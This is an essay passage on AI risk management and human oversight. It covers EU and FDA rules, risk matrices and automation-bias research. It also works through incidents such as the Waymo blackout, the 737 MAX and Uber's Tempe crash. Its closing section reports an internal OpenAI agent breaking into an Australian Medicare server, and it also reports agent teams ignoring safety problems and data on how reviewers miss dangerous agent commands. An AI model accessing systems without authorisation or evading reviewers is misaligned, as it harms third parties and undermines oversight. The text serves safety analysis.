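Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluates them, and adopts measures against them. It should first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must judge the remaining risk acceptable and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. This process resembles the five-step method and shares the military standard's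 preference for reducing risk through design. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, according to SpringLex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, an annotated copy of the law.

The current wording of the oversight rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article has no table that converts a risk into a level of oversight. It does set an exact requirement for one use, remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately. That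 requirement has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

So a provider can usually comply without having a person approve each decision, as long as people can step in effectively, which is hard to verify. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well oversight works. Only an experiment can show whether anyone presses a stop button in time, since a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

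Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending regulation that postponed the rules but did not change the wording of either article. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission may also limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to some products where other EU law gives at least equal protection.

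One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards detailing how companies should comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard as published, on quality management. For now, each provider has to work out for itself what "commensurate" means.

### Influence and consequence in drug regulation

In draft guidance of January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a similar rule for AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Model risk combines two factors. *Model influence* is how much the model's output contributes to a decision compared with other evidence, and *decision consequence* is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be. The higher the model risk, the more evidence the company should supply that the model is credible for that use.

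Suppose a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a model alone decides which patients can go home after a dose without monitoring. The model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high. If doctors also used a reliable blood test, the model's influence would fall, but the consequence would stay the same. The shop could reduce its agent's influence in a similar way by having its payment software check the card company's dispute records before each refund, so that the payment would no longer depend only on the agent's assessment of what the shop owes.

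As in the military standard, a high rating requires better evidence about the system. This avoids relying on a reviewer's attention, but it works only where testing can supply that evidence.

### Testing the rules against the formula

The break-even formula gives some support to tiers based on severity, because it can produce Dayos's three tiers from severity alone. Suppose every kind of failure happens once in 10,000 requests, and the shop's usual figures apply: a $4 gain, a $1.50 check and an 80% catch rate. The agent should then work alone where a failure would cost less than $18,750, with review where it would cost up to $125,000, and not at all above that.

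But the boundaries depend on the failure rate. At 1 in 100,000 they become $187,500 and $1.25 million, so a $150,000 failure would drop from the top tier to the bottom one. Setting tiers without probability therefore works best when the failure rate is similar for everything on the list.

The formula also shows a gap in the rules, none of which sets a minimum catch rate for approval to count as a safeguard. Dayos's rule covers whether review is feasible, but that is roughly a question about its cost. A rule that simply adds a reviewer as severity rises can therefore prescribe the $1.50 check even at a 30% catch rate, where it was never the best choice.

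Another problem is deciding what to rate. Suppose a customer asks where her parcel is, and the agent's reply discloses someone else's address. Several reasonable readings of the rules give very different answers.

| Rule | What the shop rates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | The $20,000 cost | Negligible: safety-specific testing |
| MIL-STD-882E | The worst possible injury | Catastrophic: full analysis, including code |
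| Dayos's tiers | The type of request, a status inquiry | The agent works alone |
| Dayos's tiers | The failure, which is severe and irreversible | The agent is barred |
| IMDA's checkpoints | The action, a message to an outsider | A person approves it |

The shop should rate each possible failure rather than each type of request, because a harmless type of request can still lead to a severe failure. It should base the rating on the worst credible outcome, as it does for the severity cap. Rating only request types is quicker, but it is safe only if somebody has first worked through the failures possible within each type.

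### When a matrix ranks the smaller risk higher

Rules that combine probability and severity in a matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating, because each cell covers a wide range of values. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described this weakness in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008).

The military standard's matrix for ordinary hazards can assign a higher risk level to the fault with the lower expected loss. Suppose one fault would cost $10 million and has a 2 in a million chance of occurring over the life of the equipment, while another would cost $9 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Both chances count as "remote". The first fault's severity is Catastrophic, so its risk is Serious, and the second's is Critical, so its risk is Medium. The expected loss is $20 from the first and $900 from the second.

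Cox also argues, more damagingly, that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when severe failures are rare and mild ones are common, which is the usual pattern. Suppose the shop calls a failure severe if it costs over $50,000 and likely if it has more than a 50% chance of happening in a year. A failure that is both severe and likely is rated High, one that is only severe or only likely is Medium, and one that is neither is Low.

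| Failure | Chance in a year | Cost | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | $5,000 | Medium | $3,500 |
| B | 38% | $37,000 | Low | $14,060 |
| C | 10% | $65,000 | Medium | $6,500 |

Failure B has the lowest rating but by far the largest expected loss. Ranking A and B at random would be better, since it would put B above A half the time. An owner who fears ruin might defend ranking C above B, because C causes a larger loss when it happens. That argument can't justify ranking A above B, because A is less severe and has a smaller expected loss.

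Defenders of matrices reply that the tool is meant for screening. A team with hundreds of hazards needs a quick way to choose which to study first, and it can then do proper calculations for those. This is partly consistent with the military standard, which generally puts measured rates ahead of verbal levels where good data exist. The reply is fair as long as the team goes on to study the hazards that matter. But when a team screens hazards, it also chooses which ones get no further study, and in the example the shop would drop B.

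The shop can check whether its screen is safe by looking at the worst failure that could still count as Low. Here that is a 50% chance of losing $50,000, an expected loss of $25,000 a year. If the shop wouldn't accept that without further review, its boundaries are too high. It should also add up the Low failures, because twenty failures like B would together cost about $281,000 a year, more than the $200,000 the agent saves.

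Cox's objection doesn't apply in the same way to the software criticality matrix, which doesn't include probability. The standard states that the matrix is not an assessment of risk. It sets a minimum amount of work, and the team assesses the risk after doing that work. This is a better model for the shop than a matrix of guessed probabilities. For its own rule, the shop could identify the failure that matters most for each action and require approval only where a limit in the software isn't enough.

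| Action | Failure that matters most | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about an order | A stranger receives an address | The agent can open only the logged-in customer's record, and a clerk checks replies until tests support dropping the check |
| Pay up to $100 | The agent misreads the policy for thousands of customers | The agent works alone under a daily limit, after a manager has reviewed its reading of the policy |
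| Pay $100 to $200 | The shop pays twice or on the wrong order | The software checks for card disputes, and a supervisor who can see the message and the order releases the payment |
| Close an account | The customer only wanted to cancel an order | The agent works alone if the shop keeps the data for 30 days, and otherwise a clerk does it |
| Delete order records | The shop loses its database | The agent has no permission to do it |

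## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch failures

Two rows of the shop's rule depend on a person noticing a mistake. A clerk checks replies for a stranger's address, and a supervisor releases payments between $100 and $200. Dayos relies on an engineer in a similar way. Both companies assume that adding a person reduces the harm from a severe failure, and the shop puts the catch rate at 80%, though it has never measured it. Psychologists and engineers were testing whether adding a person helps long before AI agents existed, and most of their results are discouraging.

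### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about the control rooms of industrial plants, is the classic statement of the problem. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to specify, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Watching gives the operator no practice, so manual skill fades and rarely used knowledge becomes harder to recall. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator who has to step in suddenly knows little beyond what the alarm shows. Taking over also requires more skill than routine work because something has already gone wrong. Since operators get less practice as the machine becomes more reliable, Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment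 in training.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Some of this fits the refund shop badly, because a clerk who reads replies all day has something to do and comparing two names takes no rare skill. But if the agent discloses an address once in 5,000 requests, a clerk who checks 200 replies a day will still see a disclosure only about once every five weeks. The first reviewers will also have years of experience handling refunds by hand, which their successors will lack. Bainbridge raised the same concern about plants whose supervisors were former manual operators.

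### Automation bias and complacency

*Complacency* means checking a machine too little because it has worked well so far. *Automation bias*, which overseers should be aware of under the EU's AI Act, can lead to two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and a commission error by following the machine's advice although other information contradicts it. For example, a supervisor who approves the agent's refund on the wrong order makes a commission error.

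Skitka's *Automation*, a report on NASA-funded experiments, compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students flew simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Those averages correspond to catch rates of 59% with the aid and 97% without it.

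Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the experimenter had told them that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right.

Those students had only a short training session and faced no penalty for mistakes. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a more demanding task in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They trained 56 engineering students for four and a half hours to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. On another day, 42 of the students worked with an aid that diagnosed faults, after being explicitly warned to check its diagnoses. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students accepted.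 Of the 14 who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

Laziness explains only part of this, because 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Some people in such experiments seem to notice the contradiction and dismiss it, while others seem to look at the readings without noticing it. The students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, and those who missed it spent about as long as they had on the correct diagnoses. So a record in the shop's software that the supervisor opened the customer's message is poor evidence that she compared the names. She needs to see the message, but seeing it won't guarantee that she catches most errors.

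Pooled results from 18 experiments show that people generally performed better with more automation while the machine was working. Nine of the experiments also measured how well people took over after a breakdown, and in five of them people did worse with more automation. The decline was greatest where the machine had moved from analysing the situation to choosing the action. This suggests that for large refunds the agent should set out the order, the message and the relevant line of the policy, and leave the supervisor to decide the amount. The evidence is indirect, because taking over from a broken machine is a different task from spotting a wrong refund.

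### Adding a second person, or an expert

Two reviewers who each catch 80% of failures would together catch 96% if they worked independently. Skitka tested the effect of a second person with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, and working in pairs made no significant difference, either for these events or for wrong instructions. If the partners had watched independently, the pairs should have missed about 10% of the events instead of about 30%, and the experiment was large enough to detect a gap of that size. The second student also had multiplication problems to do, and only the first could press the buttons. That weakens the test, but a second reviewer in an office usually has other work too. Under the EU's rule for biometric matches, two people must confirm a match separately, which at least keeps one from relying on the other.

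Professional experience might help more. For the largest of these experiments, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Most of the researchers work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to pay back, and the professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen had done.

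Some of the professionals decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals followed its advice as readily as the others followed the fair model's. Without AI, the professionals had favoured women, but with the generic model they favoured men, so human review did not filter out the bias.

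However, these people often overrode the model. Even when it put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. They overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. A reviewer who often overrides the machine may still catch few of its mistakes. The experiment doesn't give a catch rate for the shop, because it involved a steady bias across many choices, not a rare, severe failure.

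### What users of AI agents approve, and what they miss

The best field data come from programmers, whose agents often ask permission before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic infers that many people click without reading. That may be true, but the approval rate isn't enough to establish this, because nearly all the requests may deserve approval.

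Suppose the shop's agent drafts a disclosure once in 5,000 requests and reviewers wrongly stop 2% of good replies. Reviewers who catch 80% of the disclosures will approve 97.98% of all replies, compared with 98.00% for reviewers who catch none. Over a year of 50,000 requests, the difference is eight approvals.

To measure how often human reviewers catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had an outside firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been hastier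 from the start.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own files may do better. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests wear people out but wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims, particularly about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

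A browser game gave a much higher catch rate. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses about 40,000 plays in which people approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught 66% of the threats. But about a third of the commands were threats, and players knew they were looking for them. The game is more useful for showing which failures people miss:

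| Kind of command | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as deleting everything | 12% |
| Making a lasting change to the system's settings | 24% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | 33% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored passwords | 35% |

Players did worst when a command had a familiar name and they could only tell what the command would do by reading the agent's history, just above the request. They approved one such command 65% of the time. They also refused harmless commands, including 45% of requests to clear out old build files. For the shop, a wrong address in a reply is more like the familiar-looking command than the obviously destructive one, because the rest of the reply is polite, well written and correct.

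Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they have moved from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but they most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or to stop the agent when it was slow or doing too much, which doesn't show that they would catch a rare, severe mistake.

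### What a lower catch rate does to the refund agent

With an 80% catch rate, reviewed automation was better than a clerk as long as the agent drafted a disclosure less than once in 1,600 requests. If reviewers catch only 30% of disclosures, the other 70% get through, so each one drafted costs the shop an average of 0.7 × $20,000, or $14,000. The agent still saves $2.50 a request after the $1.50 check, so reviewed automation is now better only if the agent drafts a disclosure less than once in 5,600 requests ($14,000 ÷ $2.50).

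But at such low rates the check isn't worth its cost. With a 30% catch rate, it pays for itself only if disclosures are more frequent than 1 in 4,000. The table gives both limits for several catch rates, including the rates for Anthropic's testers overall and late in a session.

| Catch rate | The check covers its cost above | Reviewed automation beats a clerk below |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 10,667 | 1 in 1,600 |
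| 30% | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 13.6% | 1 in 1,813 | 1 in 6,912 |
| 5% | 1 in 667 | 1 in 7,600 |

Review can be the best choice only in the top row. On the shop's figures, it is the best choice there only if reviewers catch more than 37.5% of failures.

The shop could easily misjudge the catch rate without noticing. Suppose the agent's true disclosure rate is 1 in 3,000, well inside the range the shop calculated for an 80% catch rate. The shop expects about three disclosures a year to reach customers and a gain of about $58,000 over using clerks. If reviewers catch only 30%, about 12 disclosures reach customers and the shop is about $108,000 worse off than with clerks.

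Weak reviewers also make a bad agent look good. If an agent drafts a disclosure once every 500 requests and reviewers catch only 30% of them, the rule that halts the agent at the third caught disclosure would stop it 58% of the time, instead of 99%. Each reviewed request also counts for less as a test, so to finish testing the agent for work without review, the shop would need about 73,000 reviewed requests (nearly 18 months' worth) without a caught failure, instead of 27,500.

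### Asking for fewer approvals

Claude Code's users approve nearly every command, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch failures. It does show that people will object when they have a real decision to make.

The shop can have a program pick out the replies worth reading, such as those in which a name or postcode doesn't match the customer's login. Suppose it flags 5% of replies and these include 90% of the disclosures. Review then costs an average of 7.5 cents per request. Reviewers who catch only 30% of the flagged disclosures would stop 27% of all disclosures, and review would cover its cost if the agent drafted a disclosure more often than once in 72,000 requests. If the agent drafts one in every 5,000 requests, reviewers would see one in about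 every 280 replies they read, which may keep them more alert. The program would still miss disclosures caused by merged customer records if it checked replies against the same database.

Adding human review to a good automated check helps less than one might expect. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers and the check had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This may be consistent with the results, because someone examining one change known to be dangerous is better placed to catch a problem than someone answering a sixtieth routine request.

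### Testing and training the reviewers

The shop can keep planting wrong addresses after launch to measure its clerks' catch rate, as long as software stops those replies from being sent. Planting one in every 200 replies would give 250 tests a year for $375 of reviewing time. If clerks caught 80% of them, their true catch rate would probably be within five percentage points of that. The planted errors should vary, since a clerk's skill at catching wrong addresses doesn't indicate how well the supervisor spots a misread policy.

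Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The shop should therefore tell clerks afterwards which errors it planted, and watch for false alarms. Wrongly stopping a good reply costs $10, so each extra percentage point of good replies stopped costs $5,000 a year. There is also some evidence that people check an aid more after seeing it fail. Manzey and colleagues report that people who had never seen an aid fail in training tended to check it less, and that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did. The researchers observed this in laboratory sessions and did not measure whether the effect lasted for months.

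Simple reminders seem to do little. Skitka told some of the students that they must verify the aid's instructions, and displayed the word "Verify" with each instruction for half of them. Neither reminder significantly reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but it did not help students catch events that the aid failed to announce. A short talk about automation bias is worth giving because it takes little time, but the shop's reviewers would still accept many wrong refunds.

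The shop can use override rates and response times to decide which reviewers to look at more closely. A supervisor who takes four seconds over every refund, including the planted errors, probably isn't comparing documents. Someone who takes longer over the odd cases may be doing what Manzey and colleagues' successful students did. The shop should also check whether overrides were correct, because the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment often overrode good advice. In follow-up interviews and workshops, some asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out, both of which the shop can give its clerks.

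### Time, practice and responsibility

Reviewers need enough time to understand what they are looking at. Bainbridge recommends shutting a process down automatically where that is simple and cheap, and relying on a person only if the process can safely wait while that person works out what is happening. If a failure would be too fast for a person to handle, no reliable automatic response exists, and the consequences would be unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the system. With the refund agent, the software can hold a doubtful reply until a clerk has read it, and it can automatically stop all payments when the day's total passes a limit.

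Bainbridge also suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift. If the shop's clerks handled one request in 50 from start to finish, the shop would give up about $4,000 a year in savings, but the clerks would stay familiar with the returns policy and get regular breaks from checking. This is a sensible precaution, though Bainbridge doesn't test it.

Reviewers may also check less when they think someone or something else is responsible. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken responsibility off them made more errors of both kinds. The clearest recent evidence comes from teams of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared a single agent with a team made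 up of a manager agent and eight programmer agents who each built one part. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. With two weaker models, the gap was five points or less.

Having the agents review each other's parts did not close the gap, even when their instructions told them to consider the safety of the whole system. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they saw a problem, they more often ignored it or treated it as someone else's responsibility. Making one agent responsible for safety, with authority to change any part, worked with three of the five models. Adding a written safety specification made this approach reliable with all five on this task. However, catching more cases meant treating more patients and missing the cost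 target.

People may respond differently from AI agents, so this is only weak evidence about human teams. But the arrangement costs the shop almost nothing to copy. One manager should be accountable for disclosures, see the results of the planted errors every week, and be able to switch the agent off without asking anyone.

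## Failures after launch compared with what was foreseen

Experiments on reviewers test one safeguard at a time. A failure in real use tests the builders' list of failure scenarios, their severity ratings and their oversight together. Investigators sometimes publish enough to judge whether the scenario was on the list, whether the builders rated its severity correctly, and whether the planned oversight worked when they needed it. The answers differ a good deal across a fleet of driverless taxis, an airliner, a test car and an AI agent.

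### Waymo and the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had planned for this. Its cars treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. A car may also ask a remote worker to confirm its choice before it moves.

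Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But so many cars sent requests for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and cars waited in streets that were already jammed. Some stopped in the middle of junctions. Waymo eventually suspended the service, had its cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

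City supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, over 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's answers on its telephone line for police and firefighters, and the city once waited almost an hour for a response.

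Waymo had foreseen dark traffic signals, and its cars could usually handle one. It had added the confirmation step out of caution when it first began operating, and the step had worked during smaller outages. But the step did not allow for correlated requests, when one fire causes the whole fleet to seek confirmation from the same remote staff.

Waymo hasn't said how many remote workers it had, but invented figures show how the backlog could arise. Suppose 1,500 cars each reach a dark signal every two minutes and ask for help at one signal in ten. That makes 75 requests a minute. If the staff can answer only 50, the backlog grows until about 500 cars are stopped at any moment, each for ten minutes. If the cars asked at one signal in twenty instead, requests would fall to about 38 a minute, which the same staff could handle without a backlog. Waymo's main change works in this direction, as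 it is giving the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross more decisively.

Severity changes with scale too. A sensible team would give a low rating to one taxi waiting a few minutes at a junction, but hundreds of waiting taxis can hold up an ambulance. The shop's $15 overpayment also became more serious when the agent repeated it for 4,000 customers. Waymo has not published its own severity rating, so outsiders can't tell whether it underrated the larger event or never considered it.

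Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, calls the conditions unusual but foreseeable. He made that judgment in hindsight, but some earlier evidence supports it. In late 2024 an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation recommended scenario planning and emergency plans for automated transport. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had also called for planning for overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews. Their recommendation closely matches the failure, though neither recommendation predicted this blackout.

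Smith also asks what a car should do while it waits. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable state an automated car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Smith wants the definition to set a minimum standard, so that stopping in a live traffic lane wouldn't ordinarily count. Adding staff would have shortened the wait, but stopping in a better place would have reduced the harm however long the wait was. If the power cut had also brought down the mobile networks, no number of remote workers could have helped.

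At the hearing Waymo apologised and described further changes, including more training for the people who answer the emergency line and a system that puts urgent problems first. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote workers it had per car, or when it would have more capacity. Without that information the city can't judge whether the arrangement would work in another blackout.

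The remote workers may have answered every request correctly but too late, and the catch rate doesn't measure delays. The refund shop's approval queue could back up in the same way if a manufacturer recalled a product and 2,000 buyers wrote in on one day. A supervisor who can check 300 refunds a day would need nearly a week to get through them. Before launch, the shop should decide what happens to a request that nobody has answered, and test the queue by sending it a week's worth of requests in one morning.

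### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. MCAS used no machine learning, but official investigators published an unusual amount about how Boeing had rated the failure beforehand.

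The sensor measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the angle was too large during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS turned the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A pilot could trim the tail back with a switch on the control column, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

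Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might act when it shouldn't. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had rated this failure "major" in its hazard assessment. A major failure reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, but it doesn't destroy the aircraft. Designers may accept one about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure is about once in a billion flight hours, and the design must not allow a single fault to cause one.

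That rating shaped the design. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in their October 2019 final report that Boeing could have considered feeding MCAS from both sensors, but the "major" rating didn't require it.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement, pull back on the column, trim the tail, and if necessary follow a memorised procedure that cuts power to the tail's motor. In the simulator, Boeing moved the tail as MCAS would have and watched how pilots coped, but it didn't simulate a faulty sensor or the other problems one would cause. On the accident flights, the bad reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and produced misleading speed and height indications. The pilots had to identify the tail movement as the critical problem amid several alarms, and the manuals given to the Lion Air crew did not mention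 MCAS.

Boeing had evidence against the assumption. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, official guidance allowed designers to assume that pilots would react within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and found the result catastrophic. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

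In the break-even formula, severity has to describe the outcome when nobody steps in, but Boeing had included the catch rate in its severity rating. The shop would make the same mistake if it entered the cost of a disclosure as $4,000 instead of $20,000 because clerks catch 80% of disclosures. It would then conclude that the agent could work without a clerk at up to 1 failure in 1,000, although the $4,000 figure is correct only with a clerk present.

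After the first crash, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway tail. There was some reason to trust that procedure, because the day before the Indonesian crash another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they cut power to the tail's motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but they couldn't turn the tail by hand at the speed they had reached. The power later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

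The US military standard ranks procedures among the weakest remedies. Boeing's eventual fix ranks higher. MCAS now compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too large, and can't move the tail further than the pilot can counteract with the column.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software hit and killed her at about 39 miles an hour. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

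*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) reports that the car detected the pedestrian, Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicycle, switching back and forth among these labels. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. It never identified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

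Pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing are the clearest omission from a list in any of these cases. People do this every day, and a team reviewing the design with the guide word "other than" would very likely have asked what happens if a pedestrian is somewhere other than a crossing. The severity of hitting a pedestrian was never in doubt. According to the NTSB, Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division at the time and no dedicated safety manager responsible for assessing risks.

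Uber had also accepted slower reactions in exchange for fewer false alarms. When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting, so that the car wouldn't brake hard for something like a plastic bag and the operator had time to take over. A car at 39 miles an hour covers about 17 metres in that second. In Tempe the software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, and the delay used up all but 0.2 seconds of that time. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's software was driving.

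That left the operator as the only safeguard against anything the software couldn't handle. She had been watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one, which removed the colleague most likely to notice the phone. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. By watching a few hours of video, they could have found out how much attention operators were paying.

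The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. I would give Uber's failures more weight, because it had given a person a task that people do badly and had the means to find that out. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's braking on and put a second person back in the car.

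### An OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

The car in Tempe was still being tested when it killed someone. OpenAI's agent, which the company had asked to research medical spending, was also on a trial run when it broke into a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament.

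The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a site that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI later wrote to the government that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password". The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records or deleted anything.

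Nobody stopped the incident, and for weeks nobody seems to have known about it. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of past runs. The company told the government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

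In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation "during internal training and evaluation". It also accepted that it should have responded better. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), judged the timing and method of the disclosure "inadequate". It also faulted the government, whose officials had good procedures for malicious attacks but none designed for a new kind of incident like this one. The review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines, and the government backed all 18 of its recommendations, according to *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

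The three questions are hardest to answer here. OpenAI has not published any risk assessment from before the run, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had listed a break-in to a third party's website, how severe it thought one would be, or who was supposed to be watching. The general danger was familiar, since Mylius had already imagined, in a 2025 analysis, an AI company's own research agent sending confidential data where it shouldn't go. That doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI had applied the idea to a research task about medical spending.

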